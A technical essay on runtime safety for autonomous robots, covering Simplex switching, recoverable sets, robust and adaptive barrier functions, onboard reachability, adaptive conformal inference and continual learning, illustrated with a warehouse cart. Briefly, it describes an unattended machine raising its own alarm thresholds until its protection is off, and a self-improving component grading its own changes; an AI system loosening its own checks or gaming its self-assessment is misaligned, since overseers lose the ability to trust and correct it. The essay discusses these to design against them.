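Engineers originally developed the Simplex architecture to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. It combines a high-performance controller that is not fully verified, a simple verified baseline controller, and a decision module that switches between them.

The baseline controller can guarantee safety only if it takes over in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable set as the states from which the baseline controller keeps the machine within its limits, and within that set, from then on. The recoverable set is never larger than the safe set, because the safe set is based on the best possible control and the baseline controller may do worse.

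Phan and colleagues simulated a small rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and a maximum deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared. Its baseline controller brakes to a stop, which takes 0.2 metres from top speed. The rover must also stay 0.2 metres from obstacles, and the team added 1 centimetre to allow for gaps between its distance sensors. At top speed, a state is therefore recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 metres away.

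The decision module has to switch to the baseline controller before the rover leaves this region. At each time step, it simulates the proposed action and switches if the next state would be unrecoverable. A simpler method shrinks the region by the furthest the state can move in one time step. For the cart, which moves at up to 3.4 metres per second and is checked every 0.05 seconds, that is 17 centimetres.

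### How far ahead to look

One time step can be far too short on a real machine. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) built a Simplex controller for a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. They calculated the recoverable regions in advance for different path curvatures. During a drive, the decision module combined the regions for the curvatures ahead, which took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst.

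The team first simulated the robot with the same equations it had used to calculate the regions, reversing the steering commands for three seconds in each of 4,000 runs. Looking one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough, although the largest deviation was 0.98 metres. The team then injected faults while the real robot drove in circles. The table combines the results for three curvatures and three baseline controllers.

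| Look-ahead | Times the baseline controller took over | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The equations left out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits, so the real robot took much longer to respond than the model predicted. Even the last row, with no violations in 70 takeovers, is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 4%. A longer look-ahead also makes the baseline controller take over earlier, which restricts the other controller more.

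All three violations at 0.50 seconds occurred when the robot could choose between two baseline controllers, a slower one with a wider recoverable region and a faster one. In the idealised simulation, having both baselines gave the high-performance controller more room. On the real robot, some switches to the faster baseline took the robot over the limit.

In a more realistic test, a neural network that had learned from a human driver steered the robot around an urban track. With a look-ahead of 0.60 seconds, the largest deviation in three runs was 0.41 metres, and the longest takeover lasted about a second.

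Some versions of Simplex let the learned controller keep learning. In Phan and colleagues' design, the network trains on its own rejected actions while the baseline controller is in control. In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024), a verified "teacher" runs alongside the learning controller so that a safe action is ready immediately. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the baseline controller with checks during operation, so even the baseline controller can be a neural network.

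Engineers also like Simplex because it should let them retrain the learned controller without repeating the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) points out that a widely used way of certifying such systems does not allow this.

Drift is a further problem because a recoverable region depends on a model that can go out of date. The regions that Jäger and colleagues calculated apply only within the range of conditions they chose during design. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore lets the learned controller run the machine only while the assumptions behind its operation hold. This requires checking the model as well as the machine's position and speed.

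### Checking the model during flight

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, built such a check. They describe the machine by

dx/dt = f(x, u, d(x)),

where x is the state, u is the control action, and d(x) is an unknown disturbance that depends on the state. For a quadrotor, a helicopter with four rotors, d is the difference between its measured vertical acceleration and the acceleration the model predicts.

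The framework estimates the disturbance d from flight data with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a best estimate and an uncertainty for every state, including states the vehicle hasn't visited. It uses the 95% interval around the estimate as a bound D(x) on the disturbance. It calculates a safety function V(x), the smallest clearance from the limits that the vehicle would ever have, starting from x, under the best possible control and the worst disturbance within D. The safe set contains the states where V is at least zero.

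Between updates, the framework calculates a confidence λ(x), which is the probability, given all the measurements so far, that the disturbance at the current state lies within D(x). The rule for switching is

use the learning controller if V(x) > 0 and λ(x) > λ₀; otherwise use the safe action,

where λ₀ is a threshold that the designer chooses. The safe action increases V as fast as possible against the worst disturbance in D.

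Suppose D runs from −2 to +2 metres per second squared, the best estimate is 0, the confidence is 95%, and the threshold is 80%. New measurements move the estimate to 1.5 without changing its uncertainty. The confidence falls to 69%, so the safe controller takes over, even if the vehicle is well inside its safe set.

The bound D only has to be correct at all the states where V equals some single value between zero and its current value, because the safe controller can then keep V above that value. Fisac and colleagues derived a test for this, but standard numerical methods could handle only about 25 sample points at a time. In their experiments, they instead used λ at the current state, which is much faster but guarantees only that the safe action will probably maintain or increase V at that moment.

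The first test of the switch left out the confidence check. A quadrotor started in mid-air with all its learned control settings at zero, so it fell. The safe controller stopped the fall above the floor and kept intervening while the quadrotor learned. After about a minute, the quadrotor was roughly following its target height.

In the second experiment, the framework replaced a cautious bound with one it had learned from 10 seconds of flight. The new bound was too narrow, so the calculated safe set was too large. The measurements soon approached the edge of the bound, and the confidence check kept the quadrotor away from the ground until a better model based on 20 seconds of data was ready.

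The third experiment tested the framework on a change it had no data on. A lighter quadrotor moved slowly up and down with a bound of ±2 metres per second squared. After about 45 seconds, the team switched on a floor fan that blew sideways and slightly upwards, so its effect was strongest near the ground. Without the confidence check, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly. With it, the safe controller took over as soon as measurements near the floor stopped matching the model, and the quadrotor avoided the disturbed air for the rest of the flight.

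This is good evidence that a check on the model can prevent a crash when the safe set is wrong, though the conditions were easy. The model had only two state variables, height and vertical speed, and a motion-capture system measured the quadrotor's position. *"Provably Safe" in the Wild* (Ho, Shih and colleagues, 2020) reports that barrier functions failed to maintain safety in 4 of 16 outdoor field tests with a camera-based quadrotor. The causes included sudden errors in the position estimate, unexpected disturbances and a delayed response to commands.

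In the fan experiment, the quadrotor could also climb to calmer air. A worn motor would affect it at every height, so confidence could stay low everywhere. The safe controller would then remain in charge permanently, using a model that is wrong about the motor.

### What caution cost Curiosity

The Curiosity rover's fault protection prevented or cut short 116 of its 738 attempted drives in seven years, according to Rankin, Maimone and colleagues in *Driving Curiosity*. Mobility faults, such as too much wheel slip or a stalled motor, caused 63 of these. The other 53 had causes unrelated to mobility, and 26 of those were planned stops, when a drive reached its time limit for the day.

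Curiosity still covered 91.7% of the distance it attempted, and Rankin and colleagues consider the lost 8.3% acceptable. But after a mobility fault, Curiosity does not drive again until the team sends a command to re-enable driving. On average, such faults ended one drive in 12 and occurred about once every 40 Martian days. At that rate, a rover with the same rule and nobody to send the command would stop for good after about six weeks.

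Curiosity's software distinguishes between two kinds of driving error. A goal error means that the rover couldn't get where it was going but is still safe, while a motion error means that it exceeded a safety threshold and the team must investigate. Both block further driving. An unattended machine could instead respond to a goal error by trying another route or another job, and begin the long wait for help only after a motion error.

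### How fallbacks fail

The worst fallback is one that relies on the part that has just failed. Ingenuity's emergency landing relied on the navigation system whose trouble had triggered it. Phan and colleagues' rover would have the same problem if its brakes were worn. Its decision module switches to the fallback at 0.41 metres from an obstacle, a threshold based on a stopping distance of 0.2 metres. If the brakes had lost half their strength, the rover would need 0.4 metres and would stop 1 centimetre from the obstacle. If they were slightly weaker still, it would hit the obstacle.

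*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so the baseline controller and the decision module must both work correctly. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends backups that use different algorithms or types of sensor, because they share fewer faults than identical copies. For example, the cart could have a bumper that cuts the motor without using the camera or the computer. The cart should also calculate its recoverable region for the weakest brakes it might have by the next visit.

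Repeated false alarms can strand a machine that has nothing wrong with it. Suppose each of the nine false alarms in the six-month monitoring example triggers a braking test instead of a shutdown, and the test clears 19 out of 20 of them. The expected number of unnecessary stops falls from nine to 0.45, and the cart has a 64% chance of getting through the six months without one.

If operators raise an alarm threshold after a check fails, the problem may get worse before the machine stops. The Curiosity rover normally stops if its wheels slip by more than 60% in a single measurement. On sol 2086 it stopped at 64.8% while climbing a slope, and the team raised the limit to 90% for the next day's drive. On that drive the rover made no forward progress and stopped at 98.7%, its highest slip in seven years. On an earlier drive with a 90% limit, slip grew to 77.5% without triggering the slip alarm,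 and a different check, designed to detect the rover driving back and forth, stopped it.

A recurring electrical short in the rover's power source had prevented five drives from starting, so the team also set the drive and steering motors to ignore it. People can make such decisions after looking at photographs and other data. An unattended machine that could raise its own thresholds to get more work done might gradually switch off its protection. Raising a threshold should therefore require a separate test, just as raising the cart's speed limit does.

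Each retry adds risk. If the cart has a 2% chance of hitting something each time it tries to cross an icy patch, it has about a 45% chance of hitting something at least once in 30 attempts. Retrying may also fail, as it usually did when the STRANDS robots got stuck on carpet.

### When to resume

According to Phan and colleagues, the original Simplex design kept the high-performance controller off after a fallback until someone manually re-enabled it. For an unattended machine, that would make every fallback permanent. Later designs return control automatically, but the conditions for doing so vary.

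Phan and colleagues' rover switches back only when obstacles are at least 0.81 metres away, which leaves enough space for five more time steps at top speed. The gap between the two switching thresholds, 0.41 and 0.81 metres, prevents rapid switching back and forth. Jäger and colleagues return control when the robot enters a small region around its path where they have proved that the baseline controller is stable. Cao, Mao and colleagues keep the teacher in charge for a fixed period, partly to collect examples of safe actions.

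These rules are sensible after a bad action by the learned controller, but they don't deal with a stale constraint. A cart that backs away from an icy patch soon has plenty of space around it, but the patch is still icy. Fisac and colleagues' framework is more useful here because it returns control only when confidence in the model has also recovered. New measurements can restore that confidence, as can moving the vehicle to a place where the model still fits.

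The learned controller shouldn't decide for itself whether it is fit to resume. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, argue similarly that if a component of a self-improving robot judged changes to itself, it could learn to meet its own standard without getting better. They also observe that recovery from unfamiliar failures still depends largely on people. An unattended machine therefore needs a limit on recovery attempts, and each failed attempt should lead to a more severe response. Restarting the computer may clear a software fault, but it gives no new evidence about the floor, so it shouldn't reset the count or restore the old speed limit.

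The severity of the response should depend on how clearly the evidence identifies the problem. If there is clear evidence of ice in one corner, the cart can avoid that corner, but it may have to slow down everywhere if the evidence is vague and the fault is unknown.

| Quality of the evidence | Example | Response | When to resume normal work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm, not yet confirmed | One hard stop is slightly too long | Widen the margin and do a braking test in a clear space | The test agrees with the old limit |
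| Confirmed problem, cause known and confined to one place | The wheels skid in the north corner but nowhere else | Avoid the corner | A low-speed test in the corner succeeds |
| Repeated alarms, cause unknown | Several stops are too long, and the cart can't tell why | Crawl, or use the simpler controller if it doesn't depend on the suspect parts | A separate measurement identifies the cause, and the cart passes a test with a new limit |
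| Confirmed fault that also affects the fallback | The brakes have lost half their strength | Retreat at a crawl while the brakes can still stop the cart from that speed | Somebody repairs the brakes and tests them |
| Evidence too poor to choose a safe movement | The position and speed sensors contradict each other | Stop if the place is safe to wait in; otherwise make the shortest move that doesn't need those sensors | An independent sensor settles the disagreement, or a person responds |

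## Update the constraint as conditions change

A fallback keeps the cart safe for a while, but a cart that crawls for months isn't much use. To resume normal work, it needs a limit that fits the present floor, brakes and load. It can revise the model behind its barrier function, recompute the safe set, adjust an error allowance after every stop, or edit its list of forbidden places. Most of these methods come with guarantees, most of which hold only if something stays constant.

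### Allowing for the worst disturbance

Emam, Glotfelter and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Robust Barrier Functions for Safe, Long-Term Operation*, keep the robot's equations and add a set D(x) of possible disturbances, such as wheel slip or a slope. A robust barrier function has to satisfy its condition for every disturbance d in that set:

∇h · (f(x) + g(x)u) + min ∇h · d ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here f(x) is the state's rate of change without control, and g(x)u is what the action u adds to that rate. The gradient ∇h lists how fast h changes with each part of the state, so the disturbance d adds ∇h · d to dh/dt.

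The computer only has to check the corners of D(x), even though D(x) usually contains infinitely many disturbances. Suppose the cart is heading for a shelf at 2 metres per second on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6. Its approach speed may differ from the estimate by up to 0.1 metres per second in either direction, and its acceleration may be off by up to 0.3 metres per second squared. These two ranges form a rectangle. The effect on dh/dt is a weighted sum of the two errors, so it is always lowest at a corner of the rectangle. The four corners give about −0.20, 0, 0 and +0.20 metres per second, so the filter has to allow for h falling 0.20 metres per second faster than the model predicts.

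A worn motor is harder to handle because the error grows with the command, so the worst corner depends on the action. Emam and colleagues write a separate inequality for each corner. Done directly, this takes 64 inequalities for a two-wheeled robot, but they reduce the number to four by considering only the combined effect on h.

A Gaussian process estimates the disturbance at each state. The range for each part of the disturbance is the best estimate plus or minus two standard deviations, which should contain the true value about 95.5% of the time. The robots needed three such ranges, and if the errors are independent, all three contain the true values only about 87% of the time.

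In their first experiment, wheeled robots learned the disturbance while driving around an arena. They began with a wide fixed range, updated the estimate after every 50 readings, and drove toward the places where the estimate was most uncertain. In one quarter of the arena, the team multiplied every command by 0.8 to imitate a fault. The estimated ranges covered the effect of this fault, and the robots never violated the collision limit.

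The second experiment measured how much this caution slows the robots. For 30 minutes, seven robots repeatedly swapped places across a circle, all passing through the middle. With an ordinary barrier function, they completed 82 swaps but first violated the collision limit after five. With the robust version, they completed 42 swaps with no violations. Three of those 42 took unusually long, probably because of network delays, so the method itself may reduce the number of swaps by less than half.

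Half an hour is a short test for a method intended for long-term operation. The robots in the second experiment also used a disturbance model from earlier data and didn't update it. Emam and colleagues assume the disturbance varies by place but not over time, and leave changes over time to later work. Under this assumption, a cart that pooled its July and January readings would average the floor conditions of the two months.

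### Adapting the model while moving

Adaptive barrier functions revise the model continuously. Taylor and Ames (2019), in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, add an unknown parameter θ to the equations:

dx/dt = f(x) + F(x)θ + g(x)u.

For a car, θ could be its rolling resistance, and F(x) describes how that resistance affects the motion. The controller uses an estimate θ̂ and updates it by

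dθ̂/dt = −γ ∇h · F(x),

where γ > 0 sets the speed of adaptation. This rule moves the estimate in the pessimistic direction, towards values for which h would fall faster. The estimate never has to reach the true value. It only has to become pessimistic enough, soon enough, for the controller to compensate.

If e is the error in the estimate, the method guarantees that h − e²/(2γ) never falls. This quantity must be nonnegative at the start, so the designer has to know the largest possible initial error, c, and choose γ to be at least c²/(2h), using the starting value of h. With c = 1, a machine that starts at h = 0.5 needs γ ≥ 1, and one that starts at h = 0.1 needs γ ≥ 5.

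In exchange, h must not fall while the method is active, so the machine can't approach the edge of its safe set. Taylor and Ames tried replacing this requirement with the usual condition, dh/dt ≥ −α(h). In a simple example where the machine had to stay between −1 and 1, it left the interval whichever smooth α they used. They worked around this by making h constant except near the edge. In a cruise-control simulation, this kept a car at least 1.8 seconds behind the one in front, although its initial resistance estimates were ten times too high.

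Lopez, Slotine and How (2020), in *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, showed that this workaround can make the controls switch rapidly back and forth. Their own version lets h fall, but adds a margin for the largest possible error ϑ:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h − ϑ²/(2γ)).

The machine then stays where h is at least ϑ²/(2γ). Faster adaptation (a larger γ) shrinks this margin but causes other problems, so the preferred approach is to use data to reduce ϑ. With γ = 1, halving ϑ from 0.4 to 0.2 cuts the margin from 0.08 to 0.02.

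*Uncertainty Quantification for Recursive Estimation in Adaptive Safety-Critical Control* (2023) contrasts set-membership identification, which keeps a range of possible parameter values, with classical adaptive control, which keeps a single best estimate. After each batch of measurements, the computer finds every value that would explain the data to within a known error and keeps only those that were already in the range.

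Lopez and colleagues simulated an aircraft that had to keep its pitch rate below 50 degrees per second while flying half a loop. The data narrowed the ranges for two unknown parameters by 63.0% and 90.5%, and the aircraft could use 97.9% of the permitted pitch rate. On a gentler manoeuvre, one parameter's range narrowed by only 16.5%, because the motion provided less information about it. A cart that never brakes hard would likewise collect little information about friction.

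Later papers extend these methods in ways that matter for worn machines. Cohen, Belta and Tron (2022), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty*, allow for uncertainty in the effect of the controls, which would cover weak brakes. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) handles outside disturbances and wrong parameters together. Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy (2025), in *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)*, prove that a safety buffer can shrink almost to nothing even if the machine's motion isn't especially varied. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) also proves safety without requiring such varied motion. The evidence for the last two methods still comes from simulations. The 2026 paper simulates a car, a wheeled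 robot and a drone flying through a narrow gate.

Sometimes the model is fine and only the function α needs changing. In *Learning to Refine Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions*, Kim, Kee and Panagou (2024) train a group of neural networks to predict how risky each choice of α would be near the obstacles currently in view. Their method discards predictions with high uncertainty, then picks the best-performing choice that passes a risk test. This can help when a poor α leaves the filter without a solution.

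### Parameters that keep moving

Taylor and Ames, like Lopez and colleagues, treat the true parameters θ as unknown constants. If θ changes at a rate r, the quantity that Taylor and Ames protect can fall by up to |e|r/γ per second, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Set-membership identification can fail less noticeably. Suppose the cart measures friction every day to within 0.03, and friction falls evenly from 0.6 to 0.25 over 150 days. The first reading gives a range of 0.57 to 0.63. True friction drops below 0.57 on day 13, but the lower end of the estimated range can't move down, because the estimate is the overlap of all the daily ranges and can only shrink. By day 25 the estimated range is 0.570 to 0.572, which is very narrow but excludes the true value of 0.54.

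On day 26, no value fits all the readings. This proves that some assumption is false, but by then the limit has been too loose for 13 days.

The remedy is to discount old data. If friction can't change by more than 0.0025 a day, the cart can widen yesterday's range by that amount at each end before combining it with today's reading. On day 25 this gives a range of about 0.51 to 0.57, which includes the true value. Someone has to supply the maximum rate of change, as with an expiry date, and a sudden frost would change friction faster than that.

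Lopez and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe during updates if the possible error only shrinks, but discounting makes it grow between measurements. The margin grows too, so a cart that was safely near the shelf could suddenly be too close. The filter has to allow for this growth in advance and start backing the cart away early.

### Recomputing the safe set on board

Engineers have usually computed the safe set before deployment and stored it for the robot to look up. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a solver for graphics processors that is fast enough to recompute the set while the robot moves. The solver computes the set on a grid of possible states, allowing for the worst disturbance.

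| Problem | Grid points | Solutions per second, workstation | Solutions per second, embedded board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle drifting in a steady wind, 2 state variables | 40,000 | 147 | 54 |
| Two-vehicle pursuit, 3 variables | 133,000 | 112 | 35 |
| Two-vehicle pursuit, 4 variables | 924,000 | 61 | 19 |
| The same on a finer grid | 6.8 million | 4.5 | Not reported |

These speeds are impressive for a calculation that used to take minutes or hours, but computing time still rises exponentially with the number of state variables. Going from 31 to 51 grid points per variable made the four-variable problem more than 13 times slower. On a grid covering the cart's position across a 10-metre yard, 31 points would be a third of a metre apart. The cart's two position coordinates, heading and speed already make up four variables, and Weekly and Bayen recommend other methods for anything larger.

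The speed of recomputing the safe set hardly matters for slow drift. A floor that wears over a season needs a new safe set perhaps once a day, so even a calculation that took a minute would be fast enough. Speed helps when a gust or an obstacle appears suddenly. The solver doesn't measure friction in either case, so if it is given μ = 0.6 on a floor where the true value is 0.3, it will compute the wrong safe set however fast it runs.

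The solver's only test in a changing environment was a simulation of six quadcopters responding to wildfires. As the wind shifted, the solver was given the new conditions and recalculated which aircraft could reach each place first. The most important test here would be to use the solver as a safety filter on a robot whose disturbances change during the mission, which Weekly and Bayen leave for future work.

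In the dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) considers the calculation too computationally demanding to repeat for every new scene, and instead trains neural networks in advance to approximate the result for systems with up to 13 state variables. Several of the networks learn only a correction, which the robot subtracts from its distance to the obstacle to allow for its speed and turning ability. The correction can't be negative, so even a badly wrong network can't mark a detected obstacle as safe. The network can still leave too little room to brake, though, and it can't detect whether the brakes have worn out since training.

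In an unmapped building, the robot also has to work out where the obstacles are. *Learning Barrier Functions with Memory for Robust Safe Navigation* (Long, Qian et al., 2020) trains a network on laser scans to estimate the distance to each obstacle, and includes the estimate's possible error in the safety condition. To keep the network from forgetting surfaces from earlier scans, the method mixes each new scan with points from the network's previous estimate. Those points aren't new measurements, so the estimate could keep the outline of a shelf for a while after somebody has moved it.

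### Adjusting to a long-run error rate

Suppose the cart predicts an upper bound for each stopping distance from its recent errors, and aims to exceed the bound in 10% of stops. On a changing floor, it may exceed a bound with fixed settings much more often. Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, corrects the setting after every stop:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err).

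Here α is the target error rate, 0.1 (a number, unlike the function α in the barrier condition), and α(t) is the working rate the cart uses for its next bound. The term err is 1 if the last stop exceeded its bound and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009 and makes the next bound longer. A success raises the rate by 0.001 and makes the next bound slightly shorter.

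The guarantee needs no assumption about how the floor changes. Once the working rate falls below zero, the bound becomes infinite and no stop can exceed it, so the rate has to rise again. Above one, every stop counts as a miss and the rate has to fall. Because the rate can't drift far outside this interval, the misses and successes must roughly balance. Starting from a rate of 0.1, the difference between the actual share of misses and 10% after T stops is at most

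(0.9 + γ)/(γT).

With γ = 0.01, that is about 0.09 after 1,000 stops and 0.009 after 10,000. If the cart makes 20 hard stops a day, 1,000 stops take 50 days, and up to 19% of them could be misses. Reaching 10,000 stops would take more than 16 months.

The bound applies to the average miss rate, so many misses can still fall on a single day. After 200 stops without a miss, the working rate has risen from 0.1 to 0.3. The cart could then exceed its predicted distance at all 20 stops on a frosty day, and the working rate would still be 0.12. A larger γ reacts sooner but makes the limit erratic. With γ = 0.1, a single miss would cut a working rate of 0.1 to nearly zero.

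An infinite stopping distance is also impractical, because the cart could never move. Engineers could instead use the longest distance they consider physically possible, but then the guarantee depends on that estimate being right.

### Limits from language and images

After a coffee spill, or when someone puts up caution tape, the robot needs a new forbidden area, which a person can describe in words. In the home-gym simulation by Santos and colleagues, the size of the area the robot marked depended heavily on the wording. It marked 0.83 times the true area when told to avoid the "floormat and weights", but 4.04 times the true area, which was most of the room, when told to avoid the "exercise station". In the other simulated home, every description of the rug produced an area of about the right size.

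The update also has to come early enough for the robot to respond. In one simulation, updating the safe set took 3 seconds. The robot avoided the mat when the instruction came 6 or 9 seconds into the run, but at 12 seconds it was too close to stay off the mat completely and could only leave as quickly as possible.

Their system never removes an off-limits area, so a long deployment would need a way to do that. The simplest change would be to store each area as a separate entry with the original wording of the instruction, when it was given, who gave it and an expiry date. Deleting one entry would then leave the others intact, even where two areas overlap. With a single merged map, the robot couldn't tell whether a patch of floor was off limits because of the spill, the tape or both.

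The safe set also has to grow back when a hazard is removed. Starting each calculation from the previous solution, as Santos and colleagues do, works well when hazards are added. But in Weekly and Bayen's solver, a state's safety value never rises during a calculation, so starting from the old solution could never return the mopped floor to the safe set. The solver would have to start again from the new map.

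Removing an area also takes better evidence than adding one. If the camera software detects 90% of spills, a single look has a 10% chance of missing one. Three looks reduce this to 0.1% if their errors are independent, but a shiny floor under the same lamp could cause the same mistake each time. Looking from another side or using a moisture sensor would help. Only the owner should be able to remove the rug from the map.

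### No data beyond the limit

A machine that obeys a limit gathers no data beyond it. Ordinary work will eventually produce some evidence that a limit is too loose, such as a longer stop than predicted, but none that it is too tight.

The cart can measure friction with low-speed test stops, but many other limits have no such test. A cart that always returns to its dock at 30% charge collects no data on whether 20% would be enough. If it stops entering the north corner because of ice, it won't be there to detect that the ice has melted.

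Careful estimation can make this worse. In Emam and colleagues' method, uncertainty is greatest where the robots have no data, so the filter is strictest there and may keep them from collecting any. The robots headed for uncertain places, but only as far as the filter allowed. The careful driving that distorted Curiosity's terrain ratings had a similar effect.

Over several months, the cart will therefore collect more evidence for tightening its limits than for loosening them, even if conditions improve as often as they get worse.

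### Tighten automatically, loosen on separate evidence

A friction estimate that is too low slows the cart until the next test, while one that is too high can lead it to hit somebody. It therefore makes sense to let the cart tighten a limit immediately on weak evidence, but to require stronger evidence before it loosens one. If tightening a limit would leave the cart without a route to its charger or a safe action to take, it needs a fallback instead.

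The evidence for loosening a constraint should be separate from the record of normal work. Adaptive conformal inference doesn't meet this standard because it loosens the constraint after every success, whether or not the stop was a real test. The 200 successes that tripled the cart's working error rate could all have been on the driest part of the yard. Better evidence would come from a test the cart could fail, a sensor not used in the original estimate, or a person.

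A serious objection is that limits would then only shrink, and some of the methods already have this problem. Lopez and colleagues give an example with a wall on one side in which Taylor and Ames's update can only make the estimate more cautious. If adaptive conformal inference kept its tightening step but dropped its loosening step, 12 misses, even months apart, would push the working rate below zero, and the predicted stopping distance would be infinite from then on.

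Random error would have a similar effect. Suppose true friction stays at 0.6, each daily reading has a standard error of 0.03, and the cart keeps the lowest reading so far. After 180 days, the lowest reading would typically be about 0.52, lowering the cart's speed limit by 5%. A single reading of 0.2, taken on a wet leaf, would cut the speed limit by a third for the rest of the deployment.

Time-varying safe Bayesian optimisation is one way to update the constraint. One such method, TVSafeOpt, carries a set of safe settings forward in time and can enlarge it by testing settings near its edge. If a tested setting clears the limit by some margin, and that margin can't change too quickly between nearby settings, some untested neighbours must also be safe.

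Suppose spring has restored the yard's friction to 0.6, but the cart still has its winter speed limit of 2.48 metres per second. The cart has a stored bound that each extra metre per second uses up at most 1.7 metres of clearance, which holds for any friction above 0.25 at these speeds. It brakes hard in an empty part of the yard and measures how far short of the 2.0-metre line it stops. The table leaves out measurement error.

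| Test speed (m/s) | Clearance (m) | New speed limit (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.48 | 0.73 | 2.91 |
| 2.91 | 0.41 | 3.15 |
| 3.15 | 0.21 | 3.27 |
| 3.27 | 0.11 | 3.33 |

Four tests recover more than 90% of the speed lost under the winter limit, and the cart never exceeds the true limit of 3.40. If the clearance can shrink by up to a centimetre a day, the limit falls back to 3.27 after 11 days without another test. The method therefore lowers the limit over time and raises it only after a measurement, but the limit doesn't keep falling forever.

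This answers the objection for limits that the cart can approach in small steps, but it doesn't help with the rug, where no small trial is possible. It also can't cross a gap. If a strip of ice divides the yard, tests on the near side won't show that the far side is dry. It works only if the bounds on how quickly clearance changes are right.

Where small steps won't work, each tightening needs an expiry date, when the system must either test the limit or ask about it. The system can often test beyond the limit without the usual danger. For example, the cart can run its battery down to 10% while parked at the charger to learn how much energy the last part of the charge holds.

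| Limit | Enough to tighten it | Needed to loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit based on friction | One hard stop that is longer than predicted | Several low-speed hard stops, timed between two fixed posts, then tests at gradually higher speeds |
| Minimum battery charge | One trip that uses more energy than predicted | A measured discharge at the dock and a trip home that uses the predicted energy |
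| Area closed because of a spill | One detection by the camera | Clear views from different sides and a dry reading from another sensor, or confirmation from a person |
| Area closed because of ice | One skid | A temperature well above freezing, then low-speed stops that start at the edge and move inwards |
| Area closed at the owner's request | One instruction | An answer from the owner |

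## Keep a learning controller from forgetting its safety limits

Even with a correct speed limit for the yard, the cart can become less safe if it keeps training the neural network that drives it. Suppose it retrains the network every week on that week's trips. In January the network learns to take corners slowly and brake early, because the yard is icy. From April onwards no trip includes ice, and slow cornering only wastes time. By November the network may have lost its careful cornering, and the cart would then take corners at summer speed in the first frost.

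Catastrophic forgetting is a learning system's loss of earlier skills after training on new conditions. It happens because a neural network stores all its behaviour in one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each training step changes the weights to improve results on the current data. If that data includes no ice, the calculation doesn't account for any damage to driving on ice. Similarly, a network that has learned to allow for worn brakes can lose this ability after a technician fits new pads, and will need it again when those pads wear. If the cart's barrier function is also a neural network that keeps training, it can become inaccurate for ice in the same way.

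### Limits for every condition so far

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, give a formal definition of the problem. They call each set of conditions a task, so the dry yard is one task and the icy yard is another. While the machine trains on task τ, it looks for the policy π that solves

maximise V_τ(π)

subject to V_κ(π) ≥ V_κ(π*_κ) − ε for every earlier task κ,

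and C_κ(π) ≤ d_κ for every earlier task κ and for τ itself.

V is the expected reward, C is the expected cost and d is the cost budget. π*_κ is the best policy for task κ, and ε is the performance loss the operator will tolerate. The cart may therefore become slightly slower on ice, but its cost on ice must stay within the original budget.

In July the cart has no ice to measure that cost on, so it has to rely on something it kept from the winter, such as old weights, old data or a separate safety component.

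### Consolidation, replay and constrained optimisation

Elastic weight consolidation keeps the old weights. After training on task A, the machine saves its weights θ* and estimates how important each one was. While it trains on task B, it minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²,

where L_B is the ordinary training loss on task B and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The importance F_i is large if a small change in weight i would noticeably change the probabilities of the actions the machine took on task A. Unimportant weights can move freely, while important ones are on stiff springs.

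A weight held near its old value by a spring-like penalty can still move when a new task pulls on it. Suppose the spring has a stiffness of λF = 9, and task B pulls the weight towards a new value with a stiffness of 1. The weight settles a tenth of the way to the new value. If task B's pull has a stiffness of 81, the weight moves nine tenths of the way, and the controller may lose most of its old behaviour.

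The estimate of F also depends on which states the machine visited. Coursey and colleagues calculated it from the last episode of each task. Once a cart has learned to keep well away from the shelf, its last few trips may provide little information about the weights that matter near the shelf.

Replay keeps old data and mixes it with new data during training. In *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments*, a 2025 paper on four-legged robots, a safety controller takes over when the robot nears its limits, and the learning controller stores data from those takeovers and trains on it. This gives the learning controller examples from states that normal operation rarely reaches.

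Rare examples in a large store can still go unsampled during training. If 50 of a million stored readings come from near-misses on ice, a random batch of 256 has only about a 1.3% chance of including one. The cart should therefore reserve part of each batch for these readings. Simple readings need little storage. Twenty hard stops a day for 180 days, each with three seconds of 20 sensor values at 20 readings a second, would take up about 17 megabytes, though camera images would need far more.

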